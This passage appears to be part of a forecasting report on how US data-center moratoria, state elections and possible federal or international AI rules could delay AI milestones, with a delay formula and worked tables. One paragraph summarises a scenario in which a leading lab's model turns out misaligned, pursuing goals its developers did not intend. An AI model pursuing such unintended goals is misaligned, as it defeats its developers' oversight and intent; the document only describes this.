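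Technology companies increased this spending even though policy uncertainty was also high. In the spring of 2025, as Trump announced, suspended and changed tariffs, the Baker, Bloom and Davis index of policy uncertainty rose at least as high as in the first months of the pandemic.

These companies might have spent even more without the uncertainty. If uncertainty doubled and they responded like the average company in Gulen and Ion's study, they would have planned about $810 billion for 2026 had it not doubled, instead of $740 billion. At 85% growth a year, spending rises by that $70 billion difference in less than two months.

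Much of the money is also hard to withdraw. According to Mreža's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW* (2026), Morgan Stanley's analysts estimated that at least half of what Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are spending in 2026 is for 2027 or later, including land, power equipment and memory. Once a company has paid for these, it gains less by waiting, because it has already spent the money that waiting would have saved.

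McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter of 2026, before the election. Companies also cancel projects because they cannot get power or financing.

### What voters restricted in November

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) found that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio.

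The measures behind the 40-to-1 score varied. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that at least 17 were outright bans on large data centers. Others paused construction, often for 180 days, or gave residents more say over approvals. The most common approach was to cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts. The largest AI training clusters draw hundreds of megawatts, so a cap of that size excludes them, but only from the town that adopts it.

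In Sunbury, Ohio, a city of fewer than 9,000 people, more than 78% of voters supported a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts. The ban blocks a $2 billion center that Amazon planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. It therefore removes no capacity before 2028, and Amazon has more than a year to find another site. A longer-lasting measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

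These votes added to restrictions that were already common. Sunnucks's *Blue blowout* cites a tracker that counts 372 local moratoria and 43 permanent bans nationwide. The limits mostly affect future projects, since state law often protects those that already have final approval. The National Law Review notes early market commentary that approved sites are becoming more valuable.

### Texas and the other large states

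State governments matter more than towns because a company can usually build in another town. Texas accounts for 25% to 30% of the data center capacity due by 2030, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. In September, its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, announced a pause on new permits pending an audit. The state's environmental regulator resumed reviewing permits on November 17, two weeks after Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa.

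Hinojosa has promised a new pause from her inauguration on January 19 until the Legislature passes protections for residents. Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) cites a Texas environmental researcher who said a moratorium is largely within the governor's authority. Ending the industry's tax breaks and giving communities more control would probably require action by the Legislature, where Republicans still hold the Senate.

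The Senate may cooperate. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, Senator Charles Perry's SB 338 has a majority of senators as joint authors and would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks from September 1, 2027. Hinojosa has said she does not think she can stop projects the state has already approved.

That exemption protects a lot of capacity. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has 25 GW under construction, 4.6 GW with permits, and another 90 GW that developers have only announced or begun to study. A pause would apply to the 90 GW, but many of those projects were unlikely to be built anyway. Requests to connect to the Texas grid had reached 474 GW by the summer, about five times the state's peak demand.

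| State | Plan | What could weaken or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | New pause on permits from January 19, 2027 | New state rules, perhaps from September 2027 |
| Georgia | Governor-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms promises a statewide pause by executive order | A court challenge |
| Ohio | Governor-elect Amy Acton supports a conditional moratorium | Meeting its conditions |
| New York | Pause on permits for very large centers since July 2026 | A later decision by the state |

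The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Georgia's pause would survive a legal challenge. If Bottoms can impose it by executive order, a successor could presumably lift it the same way.

The election may also have changed less than it seemed to. Abbott imposed his pause before the vote, and in Ohio Acton's Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, had also urged a temporary halt to approvals, according to Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a partisan article critical of Democrats. Both parties were moving toward restrictions, so some would probably have come whoever won.

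### What the 45% estimate means

After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors of "short-term data center moratoria" that could affect about 45% of planned US capacity, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. As quoted by Freedom Bunker, the bank said that states where Democrats are likely to add restrictions account for roughly 45% of planned capacity, which includes projects under construction, projects with permits and projects that no one will ever build. Some reports turned this narrower claim into a forecast that 45% of projects could face delays.

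Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates how much pauses would delay new data centers. Rystad expects companies to add 121 GW of capacity from 2027 to 2030, and only 16% of the planned capacity in its forecast still needs approval. A Texas pause that lasts until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the 121 GW. If pauses continue for another year, they would delay more than 10 GW, and capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. Rystad expects most of the delayed capacity to be running by the end of 2030.

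Gordon Johnson, an investment adviser, told CBS News that Hinojosa's win could stall 13 GW in Texas alone. He spoke before Abbott's administration resumed permit reviews, and he assumed that the freeze would continue. Rystad's lower figure is more useful because it excludes speculative projects and sets an end date for the pause. It could still be too low if the Texas Legislature fails to agree before its session ends on May 31.

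Rystad notes that some developers have reason to apply early for the stormwater permits they need to clear land, which could cut the delayed capacity in Texas to as little as 1.5 GW. The same incentive led North Carolina landowners to cut young pines. A threatened pause can therefore speed up construction in the weeks before it takes effect.

New rules on power contracts may have a more lasting effect than the pauses. From January, Virginia will require large customers to commit to 14 years of service and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW site. Such rules make an investment harder to reverse, which raises the value of waiting. Both parties support them, so a change of governor is less likely to remove them. Rystad expects the rules to affect mainly speculative projects, which it had already left out of its forecast.

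### How investors and companies reacted

Share prices first moved as though restrictions would help the largest companies. On November 4, Amazon rose 7.4%, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also gained. CNA reported that investors expected limits on new construction to make existing data centers more valuable and ease the pressure on companies that were borrowing heavily to build. Shares of smaller cloud companies, which rely on debt and have less capacity running, fell 6% to 13%.

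The optimism ended a day later, on November 5, when fears of slower construction wiped about $2.5 trillion off the US stock market, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. The election was not the only cause. International Business Times reports that a Goldman Sachs basket of AI shares had already fallen 15% in October, when investors were worried about the industry's debts. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which can fall while companies keep building.

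Companies have mostly changed how they build rather than how much. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would go ahead with its American expansion, although the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for 2027. OpenAI also promised to show residents its construction plans and to stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. In the same week, Google announced a $17 billion investment in its first data center in Wyoming.

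News reports in election week said Microsoft had declined to rent more computing power at a Texas site from Nscale, a smaller cloud company. The decision had nothing to do with the election. *After Pulling Deal For Nscale's UK Data Center, Microsoft Rejects Texas Expansion* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft made it months earlier. *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Nayar) attributes it mainly to a long wait for regulators to approve the site's power connection. Slow approvals can therefore drive away a customer even without a moratorium.

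### Fewer buildings and later capabilities

A delay in construction causes a smaller delay in AI capabilities. The pauses mainly affect sites that would open in 2028 or later. According to Rystad, about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, and slow construction is already delaying nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in those years. If the Automated Coder, an AI that replaces a leading company's software engineers, arrives in the spring of 2028, developers will have trained it almost entirely on computers in buildings that no pause can stop.

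Developers can also move computing power between uses. Data centers train new models, run experiments and serve customers, and the final training run of a released model takes only part of a developer's total computing power. A company short of capacity could raise prices, limit free use or postpone less promising experiments before it shrank its largest run. But fewer experiments would slow algorithmic progress, and lower revenue would leave less money for the next data center.

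Developers could also get around a pause by expanding existing campuses or building abroad. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that some developers are discussing adding to their existing sites. Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia just after the election, and Anthropic told prospective investors that it was looking abroad to "reduce concentration risks." One consultant Sunnucks interviewed thought training could move abroad more easily than answering American users' queries, which has to be done close to them. But foreign sites also take years to build, and a future administration could restrict exports of the chips they need.

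A shortage would not affect every developer equally. Google owns many of its data centers, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, some of it from the smaller companies whose shares fell most. A forecast of when the first company will reach a milestone depends on the least constrained developer, so a shortage at smaller cloud companies might change which company gets there first more than it changes the date.

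The gap between Rystad's 170 GW and 177 GW, about 4%, suggests a delay of roughly 11 days to three and a half months. The low end assumes that the largest training run shrinks by the same 4% and that compute in those runs is still growing fourfold a year. The high end assumes that capabilities depend on total data center capacity, which Rystad expects to grow by about 25 GW a year in 2029 and 2030. The high end is closer to the truth if power has become the main limit on training by then, because developers could no longer increase their largest runs fourfold a year by taking a bigger share of existing capacity.

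A national moratorium would be much more serious, because developers could not avoid it by moving to another state. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, but to become law before 2029 it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If enacted, its effect on training would depend on whether it exempted sites under construction, as most state and local moratoria do.

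## How should a timeline model represent US policy?

A forecaster should first estimate when a milestone will arrive if the government does nothing new, then adjust that date for policy separately. The adjustment requires the chance that a rule will slow training, the date it would take effect, the speed of progress under it, and how long it would last. With the illustrative numbers below, a one-in-ten chance of a rule that cuts progress to 70% of its usual speed for four years moves the average arrival date by about two weeks and does not move the median. If the rule takes effect before the milestone arrives, the average delay is about a year.

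### What published forecasts assume

Most forecasting models don't include policy. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how older ones worked. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and forecast when developers would have that much. Tom Davidson's model and Epoch AI's *GATE* estimated the compute requirement the same way and also included the speedup from automating AI research.

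The AI Futures Project decided only in the summer of 2026 to leave government slowdowns out of its forecast dates. It concedes that its earlier supplementary materials implied the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Differences between its older and newer dates may therefore reflect both new views about technology and a change in what the dates measure.

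*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, gives the team's median dates for the Automated Coder, which range from 2027 to 2030. One forecaster puts the probability of reaching it at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering the group's model estimates of 70% and nearly 90%. These figures are convenient here because they don't already include policy effects, so a forecaster can add them directly.

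Policy plays a larger part in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario from 2025 with a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. In the slowdown, the leading company learns that its best model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and shuts it down. The government also uses the Defense Production Act to control the supply of compute. The turning point is a discovery inside a company, so it resembles the crisis route more than the electoral one. Forecasters cannot derive a probability weight for policy from the two endings.

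Survey respondents usually estimate when something will happen, not when it could. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they would agree by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047. Respondents who expected regulation should already have allowed for its effect, but the medians don't show by how much. Questions on the forecasting site Metaculus have the same problem.

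The survey's definition also requires the system to be commercially available, so a ban on release alone could delay this milestone but not the Automated Coder.

Policy can also make AI arrive sooner. Some participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) listed recent federal actions that "have shortened timelines" among the factors behind their answers. A modeler who adjusts only for restrictions is assuming that the technical forecast already reflects any help from the government.

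### Models with a setting for policy

Users of *GATE* can cap the largest training runs, tax hardware or change how much society invests in AI research to see how the path of automation changes. The standard version assumes a single benevolent planner who makes all investment decisions to maximize consumption over time. It does not include companies that might rush a training run before a deadline or lose ground to a rival. An optional setting adds uncertainty about how much of the economy AI can automate, but not about what Congress will do.

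*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* comes with a web tool that converts any path of compute over time into a path for the length of task AI can complete. A forecaster could enter the compute path that a legal cap would allow. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), which models how households save while they wait for AI, takes the arrival date as given and acknowledges that this leaves out policy.

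The most explicit treatment is by the economist Li Gan. His *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. It compares six rules, including a pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, and a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. At full speed, half of the compute goes to capability research, and the laboratory needs 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan took the 18-month figure and several others from the AI Futures Project, so his results are not independent evidence about dates.

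In all of these models, a user or regulator imposes the policy. A forecast of actual dates must also include the chance that the government never adopts it or that a later government drops it.

### The delay from a single rule

Let *X* be the number of years from January 2027 until the milestone would arrive without the rule. The rule takes effect after *a* years, slows progress to a fraction *s* of its usual speed, and lasts *D* years. The delay depends on *X*.

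1. *Before the rule takes effect (X ≤ a).* The delay is zero.
2. *While the rule is in force (a < X ≤ a + sD).* When the rule takes effect, *X* − *a* years of work at normal speed remain. At the lower speed they take (*X* − *a*)/*s* years. The delay is the difference, (*X* − *a*)(1 − *s*)/*s*.
3. *After repeal (X > a + sD).* Developers have made only *sD* years of progress in *D* years, so the delay is *D*(1 − *s*), however late the milestone was due.

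Suppose the rule takes effect in January 2030 (*a* = 3), cuts progress to 70% of its usual speed (*s* = 0.7) and lasts four years (*D* = 4).

- A milestone due in 2029 arrives on time.
- A milestone due in January 2032 has two years of work left when the rule takes effect. That work takes 2.86 years, so the milestone slips 0.86 years, to November 2032.
- A milestone due in January 2040 arrives after repeal. Developers made 2.8 years of progress in four, so it slips 1.2 years, to March 2041.
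- If nobody ever repeals the rule, the ten years of work left before January 2040 take 14.3 years, and the milestone slips 4.3 years, to April 2044.

Whether the rule lasts four years or forty doesn't affect the milestone due in January 2032, because developers would reach it while the rule was in force either way. Repeal affects only milestones that would otherwise have come after October 2032. A forecaster with a short timeline should therefore spend more effort estimating when a rule could bind than how long it would last.

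### Weighting the delay by its chance

Three routes could produce a binding rule on AI training. For illustration, suppose there is a 15% chance that Congress enacts one by the end of 2028, a 10% chance that a crisis produces one, and a 20% chance that a new government adopts one in 2029 or later. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one produces a rule is 1 − (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80), or about 39%.

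Most such rules would not slow any developer. Officials might never use an emergency power, or might set a compute threshold above what developers plan to use. If a quarter of the rules slow training, the chance of a slowdown is about 10%. The earlier estimates were 2% to 8% for a limit that binds by the end of 2028 and 4% to 13% for one that binds in the next president's first two years, which would give a combined chance of 6% to 20%.

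The adjustment also needs a forecast to work on. Suppose a forecaster spreads 60% of the probability evenly over 2027 to 2029, 20% over 2030 to 2034, and the last 20% over 2035 to 2054. The first two figures match the AI Futures Project forecast of 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035, and the last is an assumption. The average delay if the rule takes effect is then:

- 60% of the probability lies before January 2030, where the delay is zero.
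- 11.2% lies between January 2030 and October 2032, where the delay averages 0.6 years.
- 28.8% lies later, where the delay is 1.2 years.

The sum is 0.112 × 0.6 + 0.288 × 1.2 = 0.41 years, or five months. Multiplying by the 10% chance of the rule gives 15 days.

| | Date without a rule | 10% chance of a four-year rule | 10% chance of a permanent rule | Four-year rule for certain | Permanent rule for certain |
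|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | July 2029 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Mean | August 2032 | 15 days later | 55 days later | 5 months later | 18 months later |
| 90th percentile | January 2045 | 6 weeks later | 6 months later | 14 months later | 6.4 years later |

The median does not move because half of the probability falls before July 2029, while no rule is in force. The 90th percentile, the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure the milestone will have arrived, moves a lot. The mean lies between the two, but it has no finite value for forecasters who think the milestone may never come, who should report percentiles instead.

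Other changes to timelines are much larger than 15 days. In April 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, the AI Futures Project reported. Every forecaster tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* who updated between January and April 2026 also moved to an earlier date. A forecaster whose median is before 2030 will usually gain more accuracy from better evidence about AI progress than from better estimates of the odds of legislation.

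The single start date of January 2030 is a simplification. If a rule from the current Congress took effect in mid-2028, a crisis rule in January 2029 and a new government's rule in January 2031, and a quarter of each slowed training, the average delay would be about 19 days instead of 15. The median would move later by less than a week.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input from the worked example, except the last, which replaces the slowdown with a two-year halt. The last two columns show averages over the forecast in the previous section.

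| Rule | Due July 2029 | Due January 2032 | Due January 2040 | Average delay if the rule takes effect | Average delay at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0 | 0.86 years | 1.2 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| Takes effect January 2028 | 0.64 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 8 months | 24 days |
| Takes effect January 2032 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| Progress at 90% of usual speed | 0 | 0.22 years | 0.4 years | 2 months | 5 days |
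| Progress at 50% of usual speed | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 9 months | 26 days |
| Lasts one year | 0 | 0.3 years | 0.3 years | 1 month | 4 days |
| Lasts ten years | 0 | 0.86 years | 3 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| Never repealed | 0 | 0.86 years | 4.3 years | 18 months | 55 days |
| Two-year halt | 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 10 months | 29 days |

In a halt, *s* is zero, so nothing arrives under the rule and the formula for arrival under it no longer applies. Every milestone due after January 2030 slips by two years. A two-year halt therefore delays milestones more than four years at 70% speed, even though it lasts half as long.

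The values in the last column are proportional to the chance of the rule. The worked example gives 9 days at a 6% chance and 30 days at 20%. Even doubling the assumed chance of a real slowdown moves the mean by only a month.

When a rule's duration is uncertain, the model should average the possible delays, not the possible durations. Suppose a milestone is due in January 2040 and the rule is equally likely to last four years or thirty. The delay is 1.2 years in the first case and 4.3 in the second, for an average of 2.7. If the model averages the durations first, it gets 17 years, and the formula then gives a delay of 4.3 years, which is far too high.

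*D* should last only until the limit stops slowing training, which may be long before repeal. For a statute that takes effect in January 2030, a modeler might assign a large probability to *D* being three years, because a new president could take office in January 2033, and spread the remaining probability over longer durations.

### How much would a rule slow progress?

Gan's model gives some support for setting *s* to 0.7. In that model, the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses, so a rule that halved that compute would slow progress to √0.5, or about 71%, of its usual speed.

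The AI Futures Project's proposed rules would be stricter. Companies might have to use 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for capability research. The group assumes that the safety work would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5% of compute would, so capability research would effectively get 10% instead of the usual half. Under Gan's square-root relationship, progress would run at √0.2, or about 45%, of its usual speed.

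*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leads to a different calculation because it ties the pace of progress to the growth of compute, not the amount. If compute for training and experiments normally grows fourfold a year, a rule that held growth to twofold would give *s* = 0.5, and one that held it to about 2.6-fold would give *s* = 0.7. The paper tests one part of the theory on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in each. It describes the evidence as limited, and the relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models.

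The two approaches give different results for a rule that cuts compute in half once and then lets it grow as before. Under Gan's equation, the laboratory stays slower than it would have been for as long as the cut lasts. In the other model, progress eventually returns to its usual rate after a one-time setback, so a constant *s* would overstate the delay from a long-lasting rule. Nobody has tested which is more accurate for frontier laboratories. Modelers should try both, especially for milestones in the 2040s.

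No single value of *s* fits every stage of development either. The AI Futures Project also proposes that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It estimates that this would slow progress more at high capability levels than at low ones, whereas fixing shares of compute would cause most of its delay early. Even a complete pause would not quite bring *s* to zero, because staff could still make models cheaper to run and store up data for later training.

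Each fraction is relative to the speed of progress in the same year without a rule. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that deliberately paced automated AI research might still advance much faster than AI does today. If progress in 2031 would have been three times as fast as in 2026, a rule with *s* = 0.7 would leave it about twice as fast as in 2026.

### Time that developers could win back

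The formula assumes that developers never make up lost progress. This is too pessimistic about their progress if they keep buying chips while a rule is in force. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It could use the rest to catch up.

His equations allow an estimate of the delay. Research capacity, the square root of compute, doubles every year. The work done in the *T* years after the Automated Coder is therefore proportional to 2^*T* − 1, and the 18 months from there to top-expert AI take 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of work. If a one-year halt comes first, the laboratory has to do the same work between year 1 and year *T*, when it can do 2^*T* − 2 units. Setting that equal to 1.83 gives *T* = 1.94 years, or 23 months, so a 12-month halt delays top-expert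 AI by about five months.

That figure assumes companies keep up their purchases through the halt, but a rule against training might also lead them to build less. If they built half as much, more of the year would be permanently lost. Still, the direction is clear enough that *D*(1 − *s*) is better read as a ceiling than as a best guess for milestones well after repeal. The AI Futures Project raises the same possibility for international agreements: if one broke down, unused compute could make progress very fast.

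A worldwide forecast must also account for Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, much longer than the US lead of four to eight months, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. It concludes that domestic rules can gain "at most a year or so." Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the same process and also gets 12 months, but he chose the settings to match that estimate. In his model, a rival with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. A modeler who assumes Washington would lift the rule before losing the lead could cap the worldwide delay at about a year.

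An agreement with China would remove that cap. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan to delay superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In Gan's summary, the two countries make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In the formula, the pause alone has *a* = 8, *s* = 0 and *D* = 5, so it delays any milestone beyond that level by five years.

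Five years may be too long for *D*. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheated could reach the frozen frontier and the less time the other would have to respond. In Gan's example, both governments would gain from the agreement for 18.9 months. That rises to 25.5 months if they also do verified safety research, and to 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The payoffs and costs are assumed, so these figures are useful mainly as a warning against treating an international pause as permanent.

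### Counting the same slowdown twice

A trend fitted to past data already includes the effects of that period's obstacles. OpenAI's two training pauses in the summer and fall of 2026 delayed it by at most 25 days, or 7% of a year. A forecast that extended the company's 2026 rate of progress would assume a similar loss in every later year, so adding a separate allowance for voluntary pauses would count the loss twice. The same applies to power shortages and to any help that chip export controls gave American buyers. In the formula, *s* should therefore describe only the effect of new rules relative to the fitted trend.

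Experts who answer surveys may have already allowed for regulation in their dates, including one who gave the Forecasting Research Institute a date of 2050. Adding a 10% chance of the four-year rule would move that date by another six weeks, which is small when half of the probability is spread across the 26 years from 2039 to 2065. Adding a 10% chance of a permanent rule would move it by about ten months if the probability is spread evenly between the published quartiles. It is safer to apply the formula only to forecasts that explicitly leave policy out.

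Delays from different causes do not simply add up. State moratoria on data centers might leave the country with 4% less capacity at the end of 2029. But if a federal cap already held training runs below what the remaining data centers could support, the shortage would not limit those runs any further. The model should use the tighter of the two limits to set the size of a run. The shortage could still slow progress in other ways, for example by leaving less compute for experiments.

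### How the routes depend on each other

The combined chance is 39% if the three routes are independent. It would be 20%, the chance of the most likely route, if they overlapped as much as possible, and 45% if they never occurred together. Multiplying these two bounds by a quarter gives a 5% to 11% chance of a slowdown.

A single event could make more than one route to US limits on AI more likely. A serious accident in 2028, for example, would make Congress more likely to act and would also help a presidential candidate who had promised limits. Success on one route could also make another less likely, since a law passed in 2027 could satisfy enough voters to weaken the case for a stricter one in 2029.

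Simulation handles these connections more easily than a formula does. A modeler could repeat these steps several thousand times:

1. Draw the milestone's arrival date from the technical forecast.
2. Draw whether a serious AI incident occurs before then, and when. Use the same incident for every route.
3. Draw whether Congress passes a rule, and then who wins in 2028. Raise the chance of a rule in both cases if there was an incident.
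4. If there is a rule, draw when it takes effect, how much it slows training and when it stops binding. Let the result of the 2032 election affect the last of these.
5. Apply the formula, and record the new arrival date.

### Faster AI brings more rules, but too late

The arrival date of powerful AI and the chance of a rule also depend on each other. Rapid progress produces more incidents and public alarm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that strict near-term safety requirements assume short timelines, so officials who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to adopt them. Rapid progress also raises the risk of a backlash. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* warns that disruption from AI could lead to badly reasoned policies such as broad bans on new data centers.

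But the rules may come too late. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy, and 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments' ability to regulate it within ten years. The survey concerned Europe, but American rulemaking is slow too.

Making the chance of a slowdown depend on when the milestone is due can change the forecast substantially. If the overall chance stays at 10%, but is 13% for milestones due before 2030, 7% for those due from 2030 to 2034, and 4% for later ones, the average delay falls from 15 days to 8, because much of the chance has moved into cases where the rule comes after the milestone. If alarm about fast progress also made the rule take effect in July 2028 in those early cases, the average would rise back to about 12 days. A forecaster who assumes that fast progress will bring strict rules should therefore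 ask whether they would come early enough to delay the milestone.

A rule that takes effect too late to delay one milestone may still delay the next. Suppose the Automated Coder arrives in July 2029 and top-expert AI would otherwise follow 18 months later, in January 2031. A rule that takes effect in January 2030 and cuts progress to 70% of its usual speed would delay top-expert AI by about five months.
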